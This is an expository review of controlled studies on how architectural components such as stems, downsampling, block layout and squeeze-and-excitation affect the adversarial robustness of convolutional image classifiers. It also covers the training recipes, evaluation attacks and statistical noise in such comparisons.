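# Block-level components in adversarially trained convolutional networks: what controlled studies show

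## Adversarial training and the parts of a residual network

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by applying small learned filters across it in successive layers, then computing a score for each possible label. These networks do very well on ordinary photographs, but pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can cause them to misclassify an image. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm perturbs each training image to increase the network's error and the network learns the correct label for the perturbed version. Most research on this defence examines the training procedure. Fewer studies examine how much the result depends on the network itself, including its first layers, the size of its filters and how its blocks fit together.

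### Adversarial examples and the budget

Suppose a classifier $g$ assigns an image $x$ to its correct class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for $x$ as any valid image $z$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon .$$

Here $g_k(z)$ is the score for class $k$, $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, the largest distance allowed between the original image and the attacked one. The studies of network components measure distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker may therefore alter every pixel at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

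Researchers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write perturbation budgets as fractions. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 in either direction on the original scale. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 images in ten classes, while ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, usually resized to 224×224 before they enter the network. Many papers omit the denominator and write $\varepsilon = 8$.

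### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of adversarial training in a formula that later work has kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $(x,y)$ for an image and its label drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The perturbation $\delta$ comes from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of all perturbations within the budget. $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average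 over the data.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the perturbed image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, $\mathrm{sgn}$, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ then clips any value outside the budget. Training replaces each image with its final perturbed version and updates the weights as usual.

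To test whether PGD gets close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the perturbations lay far apart. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide network with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same network trained on natural images reached 95.2% clean accuracy. These figures are from 2017, but later studies have also found that robustness comes with lower clean accuracy.

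### Three ways to train

In standard adversarial training, the network trains on perturbations that PGD builds in several steps. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so $N$ steps make training roughly $N$ times slower. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original CIFAR-10 recipe on their own hardware at 4,966 minutes, more than three days.

Their alternative, Fast-AT, takes a single step. It draws a random perturbation inside the budget, moves it once along the sign of the gradient with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$, clips the result and updates the weights. Wong and colleagues combined this with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises from zero and falls back. A CIFAR-10 network then reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet finished training in 15 passes over the data, which took about 12 hours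 on four consumer graphics cards. This speed is useful for studies that train a hundred or more variants of a network on ImageNet. However, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a ResNet-50 was less robust after Fast-AT than after standard adversarial training, scoring 30.43% rather than 39.66% under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255.

Single-step training can also fail outright. Wong and colleagues called a sudden drop in PGD accuracy to zero on the training data "catastrophic overfitting". The network still resists the one-step attack it trains on, but almost no other attack. Minor training settings determine whether this happens. In their CIFAR-10 runs, a random start with a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% PGD accuracy, while the same start with a step of 16/255 gave 0.00%. Clean accuracy was 86.05% in the failed run, slightly higher than in the successful one, so monitoring clean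 accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

The cause of the collapse remains in dispute. Wong and colleagues suspected that the failing variants produce too narrow a range of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that diversity is not the crucial factor. They argued that the random start shortens the average perturbation, and that the linear approximation behind a single gradient step is more accurate over a shorter distance. They also showed that a random start stops helping at larger perturbation budgets. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer training on CIFAR-10, a random start only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass over the data to the 70th. In 2024, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* judged that existing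 remedies still did not adequately explain the mechanism. When architectures are compared, a variant may score near zero because its training run collapsed, whatever the merits of its design.

TRADES changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keep the ordinary loss on the clean image and add a penalty for predictions that shift under perturbation:

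$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L(f(X),Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)} L(f(X),f(X'))\Big\}.$$

$X$ is the clean image, $Y$ its label, $f$ the network's output, and $X'$ any image in $\mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)$, the region within the budget. The second term compares the predictions for $X$ and $X'$ and does not use the label. In practice it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another, as in the version in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). TRADES uses several PGD steps to search for the worst $X'$, so it takes at least as much computation as standard adversarial training.

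The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small residual network, keeping the architecture fixed, CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

### PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy

PGD accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under a PGD attack with a stated number of steps and budget. Peng and colleagues write PGD10-4 for ten steps at 4/255. This accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, because the network may misclassify more of the images under a stronger attack.

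Croce and Hein traced much of the overestimate of robustness to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. The fixed step size can leave the search well short of the maximum loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They demonstrated this second effect by dividing one network's outputs by a constant. The division changes none of the network's decisions, yet PGD, which had found very few adversarial examples before, found many more afterward.

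AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. An image counts toward AutoAttack accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

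That rule and the stronger individual attacks are why AutoAttack accuracy is normally lower. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published deterministic networks and found lower accuracy than reported for 48 of them, by more than ten points in 13 cases. For the remaining network, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts. The drop was smaller for adversarially trained networks, at 3.00 points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 2.85 for Fast-AT and 3.35 for TRADES. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training in *RobArch* scores 39.66% on PGD10-4 and 34.96% on AutoAttack, though the first figure is from the whole validation set and the second from a subset of 5,000 images.

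A correction of three to five points is as large as many of the differences between components. PGD takes much less compute, however, and researchers often use it to screen variants before testing the finalists with AutoAttack. The public leaderboard RobustBench, which ranks defences by AutoAttack accuracy, listed more than 120 models in 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every weakness.

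### An image's path through ResNet-50

ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, is the usual starting point for component studies on ImageNet. Its layers are mostly convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, over a grid of features. Each position on the grid holds a list of numbers, one per channel. The stride is the distance the window moves each time, so a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the grid. The table shows how a 224×224 image passes through the network, using the configuration that Peng and colleagues describe in *RobArch*.

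| Part of the network | What it does | Grid afterwards | Channels afterwards | Component that researchers vary there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Red, green and blue values | 224×224 | 3 | None |
| Stem: convolution | 7×7 kernel, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | Stem kernel, stem width, patchify stem |
| Stem: max-pooling | Keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, stride 2 | 56×56 | 64 | Early downsampling |
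| Stage 1 | 3 residual blocks | 56×56 | 256 | Kernel size, squeeze-and-excitation, block layout |
| Stage 2 | 4 residual blocks | 28×28 | 512 | As in stage 1 |
| Stage 3 | 6 residual blocks | 14×14 | 1,024 | As in stage 1 |
| Stage 4 | 3 residual blocks | 7×7 | 2,048 | As in stage 1 |
| Classifier | Averages over the grid, then one linear layer | 1×1 | 1,000 class scores | None |

Two layers in the stem shrink the grid from 224×224 to 56×56, one sixteenth of the original positions, before the first residual block. A patchify stem makes the same reduction in one step by cutting the image into non-overlapping 4×4 patches. Postponed downsampling removes the max-pooling layer, so the first block of stage 1 receives a 112×112 grid and halves its height and width. In the unmodified network, stage 1 keeps its grid size, and the first block of each later stage does the halving.

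A residual block computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $x + F(x)$. The skip connection carries $x$ around the layers that compute $F$. ResNet-50 uses bottleneck blocks, in which $F$ consists of three convolutions. A 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution processes the result, and a second 1×1 convolution restores the number of channels. In stage 1, the middle convolution has 64 channels and the output has 256. Batch normalisation, which rescales the features to a common range, follows each convolution. A ReLU activation then sets negative values to zero, but the last ReLU comes after the addition.

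Most of the components studied are inside this block. Experiments on kernel size enlarge the 3×3 convolution in the middle. In their ImageNet work, Peng and colleagues place a squeeze-and-excitation module, which scales each channel according to the channel averages, between the 3×3 convolution and the final 1×1 convolution. Layout changes alter the number and relative width of the convolutions, or move normalisation and activation in front of them (pre-activation).

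### Wide residual networks

Most research on CIFAR-10 uses a different skeleton, described in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The stem of a wide residual network is a single 3×3 convolution that keeps the 32×32 grid, with no max-pooling after it. Three stages follow, on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The usual block is the basic block, which has two 3×3 convolutions and no narrow middle layer. In a name such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the widening factor, here ten times the channels of the original thin design. WRN-28-10 has four blocks in each stage, while WRN-70-16 has eleven and about 267 million parameters, ten times as many as ResNet-50.

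These differences limit which findings about one kind of network apply to the other. Early downsampling has no direct counterpart in a network whose stem keeps full resolution, so evidence about it has to come from ImageNet-type networks. "Replacing the standard block" also means replacing a basic block in one literature and a bottleneck block in the other.

Wide residual networks date from 2016, and in 2023 Peng and colleagues still found them the most studied architecture in adversarial training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to researchers holding the architecture fixed, typically at some variant of the wide residual network, while they developed training methods. This made the methods easy to compare but left the effect of architecture almost unstudied. Mądry and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that, for a given set of allowed perturbations, the lowest loss that training can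 reach depends entirely on the architecture. Their smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, and wider ones did better. That finding concerned the size of the network rather than its design. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues object that the few earlier studies of depth and width let the number of parameters vary along with the design, which made it hard to tell a better design from a bigger network.

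## What makes a comparison of components controlled

A controlled comparison changes one component and holds the training recipe, data, evaluation and network size fixed. If one adversarially trained network scores two points higher than another, the cause may be a component, but it may also be a larger network, a different training attack, an easier test or a lucky random seed.

The training recipe alone can change robust accuracy more than most components do. Before comparing components in *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with Fast-AT at three perturbation budgets. Accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 25.34% with a training budget of 2.5/255, 30.43% with 5/255 and 26.95% with 7.5/255. They then used 5/255 for every network they compared. Without a fixed budget, two studies of the same architecture could report accuracies five points apart.

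A research team can use the same training recipe, data and attack for every network. Keeping network size fixed is harder, because there are two common ways to measure it.

### Two measures of size

The first measure is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The second is the amount of arithmetic needed to classify one image, which papers report as FLOPs or as multiply-adds. For a convolution with a $k \times k$ kernel, $C_{in}$ input channels, $C_{out}$ output channels and an output grid of $H \times W$ positions,

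$$\text{parameters} = k^2 C_{in} C_{out}, \qquad \text{multiply-adds} = HW \cdot k^2 C_{in} C_{out}.$$

The grid appears only in the second formula. A weight in stage 1 of ResNet-50 is used at 56×56 = 3,136 positions, and a weight in stage 4 at 7×7 = 49. Moving a weight from stage 4 to stage 1 therefore leaves the parameter count unchanged but multiplies the arithmetic for that weight by 64.

The table gives five cases from the component studies. In the first two rows, the parameter counts come from *RobArch* and the compute figures follow from the layer sizes. The figures in the last three rows come from Huang and colleagues.

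| Change | Parameters | Compute (billion multiply-adds) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without max-pooling, and no later halving to replace it | 25.56M, unchanged | about 4 → 16 |
| ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 25.56M → 25.71M | about 4.1 → 6.5 |
| WRN-34-12 → WRN-34-R, a 2021 redesign with less capacity in the last stage | 66.5M → 68.1M | 9.6 → 19.1 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation added to a large wide residual network | 265M → 296M | 39.0 → 39.1 |
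| WRN-28-10 → RobustResNet-A1 | 36.5M → 19.2M | 5.20 → 5.11 |

The first three changes would count as fair under a parameter limit, and the last two under a compute limit. A squeeze-and-excitation module takes little compute because it works on channel averages and so uses each weight only once per image.

The size of a reported gain can depend on whether networks are matched by parameter count or by compute. In tests by Huang and colleagues, WRN-34-R reached 53.23% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. WRN-34-12, which has almost the same number of parameters, reached 51.97%, so the redesign appears to add 1.26 points. WRN-46-14, the closer match in compute at 18.6 billion multiply-adds, reached 52.63%, which reduces the gain to 0.60 points.

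Matching sizes can also introduce a second change. Peng and colleagues tested an inverted bottleneck, a block with a wide middle convolution, at about 26 million parameters. To stay at that size with a middle four times as wide as the block's output, they cut the outputs of the four stages from 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels to 16, 32, 88 and 200. The skip connections in that network therefore carry far fewer channels than those in ResNet-50, which could lower its score regardless of whether the inverted shape helps.

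In other ablations they let the parameter count grow. Their networks with 5×5 and 7×7 kernels have 45.68 and 75.86 million parameters, so these comparisons change kernel size and capacity together. Adding squeeze-and-excitation raised the count by 2.17 million, or about 8%. When they later combined components, they narrowed every stage to offset the parameters the module added.

### RobArch: one network size, many components

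In *RobArch*, published in January 2023, Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 models on ImageNet. They started from ResNet-50 and varied its parts at three levels. They changed depth and width at the network level, and the stem and the connections between blocks at the stage level. Within the block, they changed kernel size, dilation (gaps between the points a kernel covers), activation, squeeze-and-excitation and normalisation.

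The researchers trained each network in this exploration with the same Fast-AT recipe, then tested it with ten-step PGD on all 50,000 validation images, at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They used AutoAttack and standard adversarial training only for the finished designs.

In the first part of the study, each variant differs from ResNet-50 in one respect, apart from any adjustment to its size. In the second, the team added changes one after another and kept those that raised robustness, ending with a network called RobArch-S. The second part was necessary because separate gains do not always add up. Networks with one of three changes to width scored 31.26%, 32.09% and 32.04%, against 30.43% for ResNet-50, but a network with all three scored 31.04%.

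The main limitation of the first part is that it tests models at only one scale. A component that helps at 26 million parameters may do nothing at 100 million, and these ablations could not show the difference.

### Huang and colleagues: several sizes and repeated runs

Huang and colleagues released their study in December 2022, a month before *RobArch*. They trained and attacked more than 1,200 networks on small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Most of these networks were used to study scaling. They cover all 343 ways to give each of three stages one of seven depths, and all 512 ways to give each stage one of eight widths. Another 64 cover every assignment of four kernel sizes to the three stages.

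The block ablations covered four sizes of wide residual network, from WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million parameters to WRN-70-16 with 267 million. Comparing blocks at several sizes shows whether their ranking changes with capacity, as it does for the basic and bottleneck blocks.

By default, they trained with TRADES for 100 passes over the data, using ten PGD steps per training image on CIFAR and a budget of 8/255. They evaluated the networks against a single-step attack, 20-step PGD, AutoAttack, and a 40-step attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds and averaged the results.

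The study's comparison of block layouts is unusually well matched. The five versions, all at the largest size, have between 262 and 270 million parameters and between 38.8 and 39.4 billion multiply-adds, so neither measure can explain much of any difference between them. The networks with different kernel sizes are not matched this way, because the team left all other settings at their defaults. The study also has no results on full-size ImageNet photographs.

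### Robust Principles: a search on ImageNet, then wider tests

The third study, *Robust Principles*, appeared in August 2023. Peng and colleagues limited the search to four components: the distribution of depth and width, the stem, squeeze-and-excitation and the activation function. They again used Fast-AT on ImageNet with networks of about 26 million parameters. For depth and width, they randomly sampled networks with three to six stages instead of making one change at a time, and looked for ranges in which the most robust networks fell.

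They then applied their preferred settings to networks of 26 to 267 million parameters and gave the resulting networks the prefix "Ra", for robust architecture. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART (a loss that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images). A fourth recipe added a million or more images from a generative model to the training set. On ImageNet they used Fast-AT and standard adversarial training.

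This range of recipes and datasets is the study's main advance over *RobArch*. However, the wider tests compare an ordinary network with one that has all the preferred settings at once, so they can show that the combination carries over to another recipe but not which component was responsible. Squeeze-and-excitation was the only component the team varied alone on CIFAR, by changing its reduction ratio.

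*Robust Principles* is also a poor replication of *RobArch*, because all but three of its single-component rows repeat the earlier scores to the second decimal. The exceptions are three stems with overlapping patches. The differences from ResNet-50 changed slightly because the team replaced the baseline of 30.43% with an average of 30.59%. The gain from postponed downsampling, for instance, fell from 2.65 points to 2.49 without any retraining of the modified network.

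### Does Fast-AT rank networks correctly?

Both ImageNet studies use Fast-AT as a faster substitute for standard adversarial training. If the two methods favour different components, the search may have selected the wrong ones. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, RobArch-S and an intermediate model that they picked at random from the steps between them.

Under Fast-AT, the three models scored 30.43%, 36.61% (the intermediate model) and 39.88% on PGD accuracy. Under standard adversarial training, their AutoAttack accuracies were 34.96%, 41.44% and 44.14%. The order is the same, and the gains are similar in size. The researchers concluded that Fast-AT was a good indicator for exploring components.

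Three networks are too few to support that conclusion for small effects. A random ordering of three items matches a given order one time in six, and the gaps here are 6.18 and 3.27 points, much wider than those between many components. The step from the intermediate model to RobArch-S raised PGD accuracy by 3.27 points under Fast-AT but 2.52 under standard training. That 0.75-point difference could erase a component's apparent half-point advantage.

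The two ImageNet papers contain enough results to extend the check to nine networks. The table orders them by their Fast-AT score. WRN-50-2 and WRN-101-2 are ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with wider blocks.

| Network | Parameters | PGD accuracy, Fast-AT | AutoAttack accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12M | 24.64% | 25.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 30.43% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 33.90% | 39.78% |
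| WRN-50-2 | 69M | 34.10% | 38.14% |
| WRN-101-2 | 127M | 36.23% | 42.00% |
| Intermediate model | 26M | 36.61% | 41.44% |
| RobArch-S | 26M | 39.88% | 44.14% |
| RobArch-M | 46M | 42.06% | 46.26% |
| RobArch-L | 104M | 43.81% | 48.94% |

Nine networks form 36 pairs, and 34 of those pairs keep their order. The two that swap are the closest pairs under Fast-AT, with gaps of 0.20 and 0.38 points. The swap between WRN-101-2 and the intermediate model is small enough to be chance. The other is harder to attribute to chance, because ResNet-101 leads WRN-50-2 by 1.64 points on AutoAttack and by 1.93 under a 100-step PGD attack on the full validation set.

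Every pair that differs by at least 1.75 points under Fast-AT keeps the same order under standard training. No pair differs by between 0.4 and 1.7 points, so the published results don't test whether Fast-AT can replace standard training for comparing differences of about one point. Some of the standard-training scores, including those for ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2, come from an earlier study by Salman and colleagues, whose settings Peng and colleagues copied.

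Fast-AT is a less reliable guide outside this family of networks. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with several features borrowed from transformers, reached 10.51% PGD accuracy after Fast-AT. *Robust Principles* lists the same design at 41.60% AutoAttack accuracy, well above ResNet-50, after another team trained it with their own recipe. Peng and colleagues attribute the weak Fast-AT result to the optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation, which differ from those normally used for such networks.

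Catastrophic overfitting can also mislead without driving the score to zero. One deep, narrow network in *RobArch* reached 61.36% clean accuracy, about four points above its neighbours in the same series. Its accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was normal, at 44.92%, but it fell to 27.23% at 4/255, where the next shallower network scored 33.15%, and to 5.67% at 8/255. Anyone who saw only the 4/255 column might conclude that the extra depth lowered accuracy by six points, although a network twice as deep scored 31.31%. Peng and co-authors published the training curves for the steps from ResNet-50 to its Ra version and reported no such collapse.

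### How large a difference has to be

Some of the gap between two scores comes from the choice of test images. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 0.21 percentage points for ResNet-50's accuracy of 30.43% on 50,000 images. It is about 0.7 points on the 5,000 images of the AutoAttack subset, and about 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a network with accuracy near 50%.

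For two networks tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.3 points on the full validation set and 1.0 on the AutoAttack subset. The component studies use the same images for every network, however, and this reduces the error. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the share of images that only the first network classifies correctly and $c$ the share that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, and its standard error is

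$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two networks differ by two points and disagree on 10% of the images, with $b = 6\%$ and $c = 4\%$. The standard error is then 0.14 points on 50,000 images and 0.45 on 5,000, about half the value for separate test sets. The 10% is only an illustration. None of the three studies reports how often its networks disagree, so readers cannot calculate the exact standard error from the published tables.

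Training is the second source of noise, and sharing test images does not reduce it. The same architecture ends up with different weights when the random seed changes. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and four successive modifications of it three times each and evaluated every trained network three times. The standard deviations of PGD accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 points, each calculated from nine values but only three independent trainings. Huang and colleagues found a similar spread on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.29 points in AutoAttack accuracy across three runs.

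If each architecture is trained only once, variation between seeds alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Adding the error from the test images, assuming 10% disagreement, brings the total to between 0.25 and 0.5 points. Twice that is a rough threshold, so on ImageNet a PGD difference between two single runs should exceed half a point, and preferably a full point, before it counts as evidence for a component. For AutoAttack on 5,000 images, the threshold is a little over one point.

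Repeated runs make smaller differences detectable. When Peng and colleagues changed the stem as part of their sequence, PGD accuracy rose by 1.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.10 before the change and 0.31 after it. With three runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. Clean accuracy rose by 0.15 points in the same step, but with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.45, that rise is indistinguishable from no change.

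Results for the same network can differ more between laboratories than between seeds. WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES has similar AutoAttack accuracy in the study by Huang and colleagues (51.66%) and in *Robust Principles* (51.79%). With standard adversarial training, its accuracy under 20-step PGD differs more, at 52.44% in the first study and 53.13% in the second. It is therefore safer to compare a modified network with the baseline from the same paper.

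Selecting the best-scoring of many variants also biases its score upward. *RobArch* compares 36 arrangements of blocks across stages and carries the best one forward. If 36 equally robust networks differed only through their seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the highest score would be about 0.3 points above the average. That is small compared with the 2.90 points by which the chosen arrangement beat ResNet-50, but it matters when choosing between variants with similar scores.

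### Which results rest on a single run

| Study | Results | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| *RobArch* | All component rows and the steps to RobArch-S | None reported |
| *Robust Principles* | ResNet-50 and the four steps to Ra ResNet-50 | Three trainings each, with deviations |
| *Robust Principles* | Single-component rows, reduction-ratio sweep, final comparisons | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues | Breakdown of block layouts | Repeated, with deviations |
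| Huang and colleagues | Placement of squeeze-and-excitation, kernel sizes | Repeated, according to the general method, but without printed deviations |

Nearly all the evidence on single components at ImageNet scale therefore appears to come from one training run per variant. The steps that the two ImageNet papers share offer some reassurance. The single runs in *RobArch* scored 30.43%, 33.94%, 34.86%, 36.61% and 39.48%, and the later three-run averages for the same steps are 30.59%, 33.87%, 34.90%, 36.43% and 39.65%. No pair differs by more than 0.18 points, although the agreement means less if the averages include the original runs.

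A single run is enough to show the larger effects, such as the 2.65 points for postponed downsampling, but not to rank a 4×4 patchify stem (31.68%) against a 2×2 one (31.91%), or two activation functions whose gains differ by a few tenths of a point.

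## The stem and early downsampling

The way a network downsamples an image before its main stages affects its robustness. Postponed downsampling, which moves one halving of resolution from the stem's max-pooling to the first residual block, raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy on ImageNet by about 2.5 points. Many other stem comparisons are harder to interpret because a new stem usually changes several properties at once.

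### Four properties of a stem

Overlap is the area that neighbouring windows of the stem's convolution share. If a kernel of width $k$ moves with stride $s$, adjacent windows share $k-s$ columns, and a pixel falls inside $(k/s)^2$ windows on average. This average is one for a 4×4 patchify stem, whose windows don't overlap, and about twelve for ResNet-50's 7×7 convolution with stride 2.

Stride sets the resolution of the output. An image $n$ pixels wide, with $p$ pixels of padding on each side, produces a grid of width

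$$\left\lfloor \frac{n + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

Output width is the number of channels the stem passes on. Stems also differ in where the network halves its resolution. The network can reach a 56×56 grid in one convolution, in two steps within the stem, or by leaving part of the downsampling to the first residual block. Replacing ResNet-50's stem with 4×4 patches changes the overlap, the stride and where the resolution is halved, and also removes the max-pooling.

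### Patchify against two convolutional stems

In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues changed the stem of ResNet-50 in eight ways and trained each version with Fast-AT. The table lists each version's accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255. It also includes results for the same networks at 2/255 and 8/255 from *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, Peng's supplement to the paper. The grid sizes and window counts are calculated from the formulas above, assuming no padding for the overlapping 4×4 stems.

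| Stem | Grid after the stem | Windows per pixel | Clean | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, stride 2, max-pooling (ResNet-50) | 56×56 | 12 | 56.05% | 42.81% | 30.59% | 12.62% |
| 7×7, stride 2, postponed downsampling | 112×112 | 12 | 57.08% | 45.19% | 33.08% | 14.50% |
| 4×4 patches, stride 4 | 56×56 | 1 | 55.40% | 43.45% | 31.68% | 13.80% |
| 2×2 patches, stride 2 | 112×112 | 1 | 56.38% | 44.21% | 31.91% | 13.48% |
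| 4×4, stride 3 | 74×74 | 1.8 | 55.75% | 44.54% | 32.41% | 13.74% |
| 4×4, stride 2 | 111×111 | 4 | 56.58% | 44.60% | 32.83% | 14.03% |
| 4×4, stride 1 | 221×221 | 16 | 56.72% | 45.06% | 33.20% | 14.45% |
| As ResNet-50, 32 channels | 56×56 | 12 | 55.89% | 41.64% | 29.73% | 13.25% |
| As ResNet-50, 96 channels | 56×56 | 12 | 57.29% | 44.55% | 32.06% | 13.74% |

At 4/255, the 4×4 patchify stem had robust accuracy 1.09 points above the original stem and 1.40 points below postponed downsampling. Both of those stems are convolutional, with the same 7×7 kernel and stride, but only postponed downsampling omits max-pooling. In this comparison, a convolutional stem was therefore more robust than the patchify stem only when it had no max-pooling. The patchify stem had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, 0.65 points below the original stem and 1.68 below postponed downsampling.

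Postponed downsampling adds little computation. In common versions of ResNet-50, the 3×3 convolution in the middle of a block halves the resolution, so only the 1×1 convolution before it runs on the 112×112 grid. That layer has 64 input and 64 output channels. Its computation rises from 13 million to 51 million multiply-adds, an increase of about 1% of the network's total, and the parameter count stays the same. Neither computation nor parameter count can account for a gain of 2.49 points.

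In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues also tested a network with the max-pooling removed and no later halving to replace it, which took about four times the compute. Its PGD accuracy was 32.86%, compared with 33.08% for postponed downsampling and 30.43% for the unmodified network in the same study. The first two scores are too close to separate with single runs. Both networks lack max-pooling, but only the first keeps the higher resolution in its later stages, so removing the max-pooling is the more likely source of the gain. Neither ImageNet paper reports a more direct test, which would keep the halving in the stem but use a strided convolution or average pooling for it.

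### Overlap, stride and compute

Peng and colleagues attribute the advantage of postponed downsampling over patches to its smaller stride and overlapping kernels. They cite a series of 4×4 stems in which PGD accuracy rises each time the stride falls, from 31.68% at stride 4 to 33.20% at stride 1. The total rise of 1.52 points is larger than the noise between single runs. The individual steps are between 0.37 and 0.73 points, and at 8/255 the step from stride 4 to stride 3 brought no gain.

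A lower stride increases overlap but also enlarges the stem's output grid. The effect on compute depends on how much, if at all, the first residual block shrinks that grid. The paper specifies that this block halves the grid in the network with 2×2 patches, but doesn't specify what it does with the overlapping 4×4 stems. The table estimates compute for the two simplest possibilities by scaling ResNet-50's roughly 4 billion multiply-adds with the size of the grid.

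| 4×4 stem | Stage 1 keeps the grid | Compute (billion multiply-adds) | First block halves the grid | Compute (billion multiply-adds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 4 | 56×56 | 4 | Not used | Not used |
| Stride 3 | 74×74 | 7 | 37×37 | 2 |
| Stride 2 | 111×111 | 16 | 56×56 | 4 |
| Stride 1 | 221×221 | 63 | 111×111 | 16 |

A third possibility for a stem stride of 1 is that the first block has a stride of 4, which would return the grid to 56×56 and add only about 0.3 billion multiply-adds, in the stem and the first 1×1 convolution. For a stem stride of 3, no whole-number stride in the first block gives 56×56, so at least one network in the series must differ from the patchify version in its later grids as well as in its overlap.

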